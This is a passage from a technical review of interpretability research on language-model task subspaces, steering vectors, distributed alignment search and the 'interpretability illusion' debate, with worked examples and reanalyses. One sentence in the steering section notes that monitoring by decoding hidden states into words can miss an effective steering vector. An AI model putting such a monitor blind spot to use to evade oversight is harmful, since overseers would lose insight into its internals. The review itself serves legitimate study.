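In the swapping test, the source state came from a prompt for a different relation. Swapping the learned subspace made the answer follow the source prompt's relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for a subspace learned from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional subspace at layer 27 restored 83.7% of the gap.

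These interchanges show that the subspace is sufficient to change many answers, but not that it represents the relation. If the labels identified only the 34 relations, the cross-covariance would have rank 34 at most, so a 73-dimensional subspace must reflect something more, most likely the individual answers. An additional experiment, with prompts that asked for either French or Spanish translations, shows this more clearly. One direction is enough to separate two groups, but the same procedure selected 92 dimensions.

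The intervention also copies between runs of the same query, so the source state may already contain the answer. Copying it could transfer "Paris" instead of the instruction to name a capital. Using a dummy query in the source run, as in Hendel and colleagues' experiment, would distinguish these possibilities. If we copy the subspace from "Japan →" into "France →", the output "Paris" would indicate that the subspace carries the relation, and "Tokyo" would indicate that it carries the source query's answer.

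Directions outside the subspace can also contribute to the answer, although they restored nothing in the main experiment. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples cause in the hidden state and added parts of it to a run without examples. With 12 examples, the part outside the subspace gave an accuracy of 58%, the part inside gave about 66%, and the full prompt gave 75%. With one example, the outside part gave only 39%.

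### A minimal subspace for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, searched for what they call the minimal viable subspace, the smallest subspace that is enough for a task. The model had to judge short arguments, answering 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. An argument such as "If the lamp is old, it is green. The lamp is green. Therefore, it is old" is invalid because a green lamp need not be old.

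The second premise of each argument affirms or denies either the condition or the consequence. The argument is valid if that premise affirms the condition or denies the consequence, and invalid otherwise. Validity therefore depends on two yes-or-no facts together, and neither determines it alone.

The method applies retention to every token at one layer, with a k-dimensional subspace U and an average taken over neutral texts. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts U to minimise

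average over prompts x of KL( p(x) ‖ p_U(x) )

where p(x) is the unmodified model's distribution over the next token and p_U(x) is the distribution under retention. The target is the model's own output, so the method needs no correct answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search for many ranks at 15 depths. Training can miss a smaller subspace that would also work, so the ranks they found are upper bounds.

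Applying retention to every token makes the test strict, because later layers can't recover the lost information from other tokens. The required rank generally fell with depth. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B.

When only the subspaces were retained, accuracy averaged 96–99% across the two models on new arguments, unfamiliar sentence patterns and arguments with made-up words. Ablating the same subspaces lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 50–51%, which is chance. The subspaces are therefore sufficient and necessary for these judgements.

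The control tasks included factual questions, recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and multiplication. Ablation left performance on these tasks and on ordinary text prediction largely intact, while retention reduced accuracy on the control tasks to chance or below. This failure is unsurprising, because one or two numbers per token can hardly preserve a list of words. The selective damage from ablation is better evidence that the subspace is specific to the arguments. Comparing it with the effect of ablating other subspaces with matching variance would strengthen that evidence.

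### Does the subspace contain only the answer?

At the last layer, one direction is enough to choose between two answers, so a rank of 1 or 2 might reflect the answer format instead of the reasoning. To test this, Kean and Boix-Adsera labelled the options in two-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, either 1 and 2 or A and B. Without intervention, the choice of labels changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

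At the last layer tested in Qwen, the objection was correct. Ablating the logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2 but did not reduce it with A and B. The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where accuracy fell with both sets of labels. At the middle layers, however, ablation did not harm other tasks that used 1 and 2, so the small subspaces there are evidently not a general channel for choosing between those two digits.

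The task subspaces could contain only the verdict, "valid" or "invalid", before the model converts it into a digit. Storing the verdict takes only one direction, however many the model used to compute it. Linear probes could read validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. Qwen may therefore have finished the inference by layer 22, where a line in the two-dimensional subspace separates valid from invalid arguments.

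Within a two-dimensional subspace, Gemma's hidden states clustered by the form of the argument, so they contained more than the verdict. But on PrOntoQA, which requires several steps of deduction about invented categories, both ablation and retention lowered performance. Retention should have preserved performance if the subspace contained everything needed for logic in general. Qwen was only 74% accurate on PrOntoQA before any intervention, so its result is less informative than Gemma's.

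An interchange intervention could show whether the later layers still do some of the reasoning. As in distributed alignment search, we could copy into the subspace only the fact that a premise denies something, then check whether the verdict changes as the rules of logic require. We could also apply the search to other two-choice tasks. If they all need one or two dimensions at similar depths, the rank probably measures the size of the answer. Because these subspaces were trained for their effect on the output, intervening on them may have larger effects than the model produces on its own.

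An outlier dimension also complicated the search. From layer 6 on, this one coordinate held 99.98% of Qwen's variance, mostly because of attention sinks. In several early layers, training stalled near a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, the value when the original model is certain and the modified one gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. Forcing the subspace to include two large coordinates lowered the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034. A subspace that passes a retention test can therefore include directions that are necessary for almost any task.

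### Readable at many tokens, transferable at few

The experiments above either patched the last token or changed every token at once. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens one by one in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". After the first full example, linear probes on any of these formatting tokens could distinguish 14 tasks almost perfectly. Differences in vocabulary made this easier, but accuracy stayed high for tasks that share a vocabulary.

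By contrast, copying the whole state of the colon just before the answer into a prompt without examples restored most tasks. Copying the state of any other formatting token to its matching position restored almost nothing in most tasks. The information at these other tokens correlates with the task but is not enough to make the model perform it.

The task information in the other formatting tokens might still be useful, because later tokens can combine information from many earlier ones, and the experiment copied only one token's state at a time. When Li and colleagues copied the state of the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, this could also partly restore a task. Erasing the task information from all the other formatting tokens would test whether the model needs it.

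Even patching the state at the colon before the answer does not always fully restore a task. On two tasks of counting colours or fruits among three words, it recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the copied state restored only the first. The representations of later tasks formed at the commas between answers, but patching those commas alone did not fully restore those tasks.

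In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that probes could identify eight tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100% accuracy from the state of the last token of the examples. But replacing that state with its average from another task never changed the task the model performed, at any of the model's 28 layers. Replacing the state of the query's first token also failed. Replacing the states of all the example answers at layer 8 made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it in 94% of cases, and replacing the states of every token in the examples raised this to 96%.

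This is consistent with the result from Hendel and colleagues, who patched the final token before the answer, a position Cheng and Zhang did not test. The two results fit together if the example answers jointly hold the task information and the model then collects it at the final token. Replacing the examples' states had almost no effect by layer 16, as we would expect if the model had finished collecting the information by then.

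The success rate of 96% also comes from an especially favourable pair of tasks. Over all 56 ordered pairs, replacing the example answers worked in only 16.7% of cases on average, and in under 10% for 40 of the pairs. Small changes of format mattered a lot. For example, nothing transferred between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop at the end. The intervention is therefore sufficient in a few cases, but it may transfer the form of the answer more than the task itself.

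Cheng and Zhang also tested necessity. Zeroing the last token of the examples at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, which is what we would expect if the other examples contain the same information. Adding noise to the query's first token lowered accuracy by 53–100% in the first half of the model. However, that token is part of the word the model has to transform, so destroying it would ruin the answer wherever the task information was. We can therefore learn little about the task from this result.

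### Steering without readable words

A vector can also steer a model towards a task without resembling any of the answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each function vector was the average last-token state after 15 examples minus the average state without examples. Nadaf compared steering with decoding by the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and decoding if the correct token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

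Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests and one passed neither. Three passed only the decoding test, and ten passed only the steering test. The clearest of these ten was naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0% accuracy, but the logit lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time.

Correcting for each layer's scale and offset closed only one of the 14 gaps counted in that check. Nadaf also trained nonlinear probes, compared them with control tasks, and found information about the answer in five of the original ten cases. For the colours of objects, the probes had the right colour in their top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control probes did at least as well because there are few colours to choose from.

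The vectors themselves also decode mostly to tokens unrelated to the task. Even when steering was over 90% accurate, on average only 0.3–3.5% of a vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers. This supports Todd and colleagues' view that function vectors trigger a computation. It also means that someone monitoring a model by decoding its hidden states into words could miss an effective steering vector.

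The main comparison between steering and decoding applied the logit lens to runs without the steering vector, so it measured whether the answer was present before steering. This makes the gap between the two less surprising. When Nadaf applied the lens after steering, the lens's accuracy for object colours in Mistral's instruction-tuned model rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

For capitals in Llama, the logit lens still reached only 7.8% at any layer. But at the last layer, it gives the model's actual next-token scores, so a correct next word would have to appear there. The two tests probably gave different results because steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the logit lens test counted only the first.

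The prompts also named the task, for example by asking for the capital of a country, so the vector may have mainly made the model answer directly. Consistent with this, accuracy without steering predicted how well steering worked (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). The experiment shows that the vector can steer the model, but not that it contains the task. Repeating the experiment with prompts that don't state the task, such as "France →", would show how much of the task the vector supplies.

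## Learned interventions that do more than the model does

Copying a part of a hidden state found by training from one run into another often changes the output more than copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes everything the model computed there. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks by Arora and colleagues (2024), distributed alignment search (DAS) typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tigges and colleagues (2024) trained a single sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole state scores 100%.

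The trained part might isolate a variable from other information that works against it, or training might have found a change that the model never makes by itself.

### A dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the second possibility with a tiny network. The network turns a number x into the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0, but any other value would change the output. Only the third coordinate carries the input to the output.

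Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that projection to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

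The direction picks up the difference between the two inputs through the disconnected coordinate and affects the output through the dormant one. Swapping either coordinate alone would not change the output. The direction would get a perfect score on an interchange test, even though the third coordinate, which the network actually uses, still holds the base value.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the last token's state, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this position to copy the other name. The feedforward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

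That feedforward part computes 3,072 internal values and multiplies them by an output matrix to get 768 numbers. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so many directions can be disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the internal values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The table gives the average drop in the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. A 100% drop means the model no longer favours the correct name on average.

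| What they swapped | Drop in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All internal values of the feedforward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in those values | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping all of the feedforward activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but swapping them along one trained direction cut the log odds by almost half. Most of this drop depended on the part of the direction that the model ignores, which has no effect by itself. The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting to the training examples does not explain the result.

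DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the feedforward weights with random numbers. Random weights can't contain anything learned about names, so the existence of such a direction is almost no evidence about what this part of the model does.

The direction in the residual stream kept more of its effect. It still produced a drop of 127.5% after the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read was removed. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. They recommend searching the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it at that token. Patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, so a larger effect does not by itself show that a direction is illusory.

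Alternatively, the feedforward part may contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that almost every feedforward part between two communicating components contains such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of them took part in the computation.

They also connect the problem to fact editing. ROME, a method for changing facts a model recalls, adds a rank-1 matrix to the output weights of one feedforward layer. In many layers of GPT-2 XL, its edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that intervention relied heavily on the ignored part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

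### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They first examine the test, which removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether the effect shrinks. They apply it to the third coordinate of the tiny network, which carries the input. The output weights use only the component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) along that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector for the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

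This calculation doesn't rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, although swapping a subspace requires a unit vector. Rescaling restores the full output of 5, so Wu and colleagues are wrong that it would make the failure worse. But their conclusion still holds, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. Its readable part lies along the same line, so it also gives 5, and the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix reads 768 directions instead of one.

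Wu and colleagues next argue that real hidden states vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a model has no reason to keep its representations out of those directions, so a large ignored part is not suspicious in itself. This is true, but it doesn't address the main problem in GPT-2, where the ignored part supplies the difference between the inputs and a nearly dormant part turns that difference into an effect. They also say that interchange interventions produce only states that inputs can produce. In the tiny network, inputs can produce only states of the form (x, 0, x), which excludes (3, 2, 1).

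They then argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since the model solves the task 91.6% of the time and their own studies often reach much higher interchange accuracies. A large percentage drop in log odds can also mean little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds halve, but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2, however, the log odds average 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting the log odds by 46.7% reduces the odds to about 6.5 to 1. That is a large shift for one component out of several that share the signal. Still, this direction would not have misled a researcher who looked only at accuracy.

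Their objection to the factual recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model output the source's answer.

Wu and colleagues say they would regard well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. In their replication, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 but 4% in the feedforward part. The two groups therefore agree on where the model represents the name order, but disagree about whether a response that only an intervention can trigger is part of how the network works. Such a response may be part of how the network works in the sense that the weights make it possible, but it is not evidence that the model uses the subspace on ordinary inputs.

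Huang and Hahn argue that their unsupervised method is less exposed to this problem because it selects subspaces for their independence rather than their effect. The tiny network supports their argument. Each of its states has the same coordinate, x/√2, along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, so a method that minimises dependence should not separate these two directions.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

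In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derive when patching part of a state has a larger effect than patching the whole state, and by how much. Their reference is whole-state patching at the same location, because it requires no training and transfers exactly what the model computed there.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state. The output here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. To first order, swapping along a unit vector u changes it by (g·u)(u·Δ), and swapping the whole state changes it by g·Δ. If u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, then

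g·Δ = (g·u₁)(u₁·Δ) + … + (g·u_d)(u_d·Δ)

Because the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1).

| What is swapped | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ, at 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
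| Direction at 22.5° | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction at 112.5° | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Direction of g, at 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The direction at 22.5°, halfway between Δ and g, has the largest effect. Its effect exceeds that of changing the whole vector because it adds 0.354 to the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. The perpendicular direction subtracts the same amount. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates the variable better.

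If g is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that the input changes. Patching the whole state therefore has no effect, but swapping along the direction at 45° moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

For any angle θ below 90° between Δ and g, a direction at angle φ from Δ in their plane has the effect

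‖g‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½‖g‖‖Δ‖ (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest at φ = θ/2. Dividing by the effect of the whole state, ‖g‖‖Δ‖ cos θ, gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = (1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

The ratio is 1 at 0°, 1.5 at 60° and 3.4 at 80°. The excess can therefore be large when most of the change in the state lies in directions that don't affect the output, as we would often expect in a space with thousands of dimensions.

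Over many pairs of inputs, the average effect of patching along u is uᵀMu, where M is the average of ½(gΔᵀ + Δgᵀ). The sum of M's eigenvalues is the average first-order effect of whole-state patching, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect any single direction can have. In the first example, M's eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The training objective determines where a trained direction's effect falls between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which depend on the model and the inputs.

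DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable and so rewards effects larger than that of the whole state. A squared error whose target is the effect of the whole state penalises any excess. The objective for the logic subspace in the previous section also had a fixed target, the model's own output.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first trained single directions in the last layer's output at the final token. Only normalisation and the unembedding matrix (and, in one model, a cap on the logits) come after this point, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the whole input.

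With cross-entropy, the trained direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a squared error aimed at T gave a median distance from T of only 3%. Only the objective had changed, so it must account for most of the excess.

The angle also predicted the largest effect a direction could have. In tasks with the same two answers throughout, the median angle between the average change in the state and the direction read by the output was 79.7°. In the 13 models that do not cap their logits, the formula's median error in predicting the largest effect ranged from 2.1% to 5.6% per model.

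The explanation also fits the exceptions. In 27 of the 28 cases where a direction could exceed T but the one trained with cross-entropy did not, the sentences tested words such as "ever", which need a negative word such as "no" before them. The base answer in these pairs was always "ever", which the models gave a probability of only about 0.003 to 0.006. Most of the possible excess came from lowering that probability further, which barely reduces the cross-entropy.

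Tanyel and Ayvaz also checked whether a second property of the inputs was reducing the whole-state effect. In CausalGym's subject-verb agreement tasks, the two subjects differ in both noun and number, as "senators" and "minister" do. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the trained direction still exceeded T in all 84 cases. Testing on new examples did not generally remove the excess either, because a dormant pathway can be the same for every name or noun.

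### Excess effects inside the network

At earlier layers, a single token usually carries only part of the information, so patching the whole state has an effect G that depends on the location and can differ from T. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, directions trained with cross-entropy had effects significantly larger than G at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The median excess at these locations was 0.14T.

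At 4,300 locations, the trained direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked each location alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Most of the changes in output were small, with a median of 0.04T.

Much of the excess comes from attention. A trained direction can make the last token attend to a word that would otherwise receive little attention. With all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

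Training with G as the target of the squared error brought the effects close to G. This confirms that the size of an effect depends on the training objective, but it doesn't show that the new direction contains the right variable. In the two-dimensional example, the direction of g has exactly the same effect as the whole state, yet half of its effect comes from the coordinate that the input never changes. The illusory direction in the tiny network also matches the whole-state effect exactly. Comparing effect sizes can therefore reveal that an intervention has too large an effect, but it can miss one that acts through a dormant pathway.

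An ordinary difference of means also gave effects close to G. The theory predicts this when all pairs change the state along one line, because interchanging the state along a direction parallel to Δ has the same first-order effect as interchanging the whole state. These results concern interchange interventions and do not carry over directly to steering or ablation.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym ranks seven methods by how strongly their interventions change the log odds, so the choice of objective affects the ranking. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. When Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and reran five model sizes,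 DAS still came first on all 19 affected tasks at every size.

They then compared DAS with whole-state patching at the locations where DAS worked best. The excess there accounted for the entire gap between the two methods' scores, so DAS had not found better locations. CausalGym also reports selectivity, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only at the two smallest of nine model sizes.

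The re-analysis did not overturn every conclusion. Whole-state patching confirmed the path that CausalGym had traced through one model for sentences with words like "ever". The sentiment direction that had scored 109.8% scored 114.7% in a new run, but with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, so it is not clear that the direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

Accuracy can hide the fact that a trained direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching. If both interventions produce the expected answer every time, their accuracies are equal however much their log odds differ.

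### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect e:

1. Measure G*, the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Try the location alone and together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, and use whichever adds more on the training pairs.
2. Report e/G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If G* is not reliably above 0 but e is, do not treat e as evidence that the model uses the location.

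In every case, they also measure e with the later attention weights held fixed. The table shows this check for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The interventions push the next word from "great" towards "terrible" or the reverse, and the table gives all effects as multiples of T.

| Location | G* | Learned effect | With attention fixed |
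|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last layer's output, final token | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Whole-state patching suggests that "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, while the learned effects alone suggest the reverse. Holding the attention weights fixed removes nearly all of the learned effect at "cherished".

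The check can also understate what the model does. If three or more tokens hold the same information, replacing one or two of them may change little. For example, in Cheng and Zhang's experiment in the previous section, replacing one token never changed the task, but replacing all the example answers sometimes did. The model may therefore still use a location when G* is near 0.

### States the model never produces

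Dormant pathways are one consequence of interventions creating states that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues compared natural states with those produced by three interventions: adding a mean difference, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and applying a variant of DAS. In all three cases, the cloud of altered states was further from the natural cloud than clouds of natural states were from each other.

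Such a departure v is harmless for a later computation f if f(h + v) = f(h) for every state h under study. In the tiny network, swapping the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces. But the output ignores the first coordinate, so it is the same as for the natural state (5, 0, 5). The state (3, 2, 1) is different because its second coordinate is unusual and the output depends on that coordinate.

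Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still change what the layers in between compute, which matters if the claim is about how those layers work.

Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case with a network that chooses class A if the sum of three units is positive. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four states. Adding the difference between the class means, A minus B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chooses A, as intended, but only because this unit now has the value 0.5, while the other two remain at 0.

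The same change can have side effects that appear only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value to the network, the altered state led to C once the context value exceeded 0.75, while natural states require a value above 1.25. A test using only low context values would miss the side effect.

To reduce such departures, they add a penalty to DAS for the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In artificial data, training only on a version of the penalty helped the learned subspace transfer to classes not used in training.

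Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures do not rule out hidden pathways. A further difficulty is that an average of natural states can itself be unnatural. In their example, the two class-A states average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that average, all three units are 0, so the network would not choose A. Checking the edit's size is not enough either, because swapping along a single direction never moves a state further than whole-state patching does.

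### Maps that can align anything

Replacing the rotation in DAS with a more flexible invertible function would let researchers find variables stored along curves or in other non-linear forms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on this function, the search can align any algorithm with any network, under five assumptions:

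- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough function can identify the input from the state. It can then compute the algorithm's variables, put them in separate coordinates, and map each swapped combination of variables to a hidden state that produces the required output. Because the function itself computes the algorithm, the alignment reveals nothing about how the network computes its outputs.

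In practice, Sutter and colleagues could learn such functions even for networks that could not do the task. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and repeated the matching task on which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS. Linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, but non-linear maps showed no such difference between layers. On a network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy.

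They also aligned Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. On the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability did, so linear maps are more informative here.

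The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When the training and test prompts had no names in common, the non-linear map failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on flexible maps, although Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that a map can pass it and still do more than the model does.

A linear search can miss variables stored in non-linear form, but an unrestricted search can find variables that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the search should be.

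Claims about task subspaces therefore assume that the model stores the relevant variable along straight directions, in a form that can be swapped without disturbing the rest. The intervention doesn't test this assumption. If the assumption is true, a successful search is informative because most networks and algorithms would not align under such a restricted map. If the assumption is false, an unsuccessful search shows only that the variable has no suitable linear form at that location. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

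Linear maps can also produce false alignments. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes reached higher interchange accuracy than the model's own task accuracy. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one of its tasks, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations avoided some of these connections but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

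Using rotations also presupposes that ordinary right angles are meaningful, which Park and colleagues' work on inner products gives reason to doubt. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), suppose we measure the second coordinate in units one tenth as large and adjust the later weights to match. The network still computes the same function, and whole-state patching still has an effect of 1. But g is now (1, 0.1), and the largest effect of any single direction falls from 1.207 to 1.0025. How much the effect of a trained direction can exceed that of the whole state therefore depends partly on the coordinates the researcher uses to define right angles.
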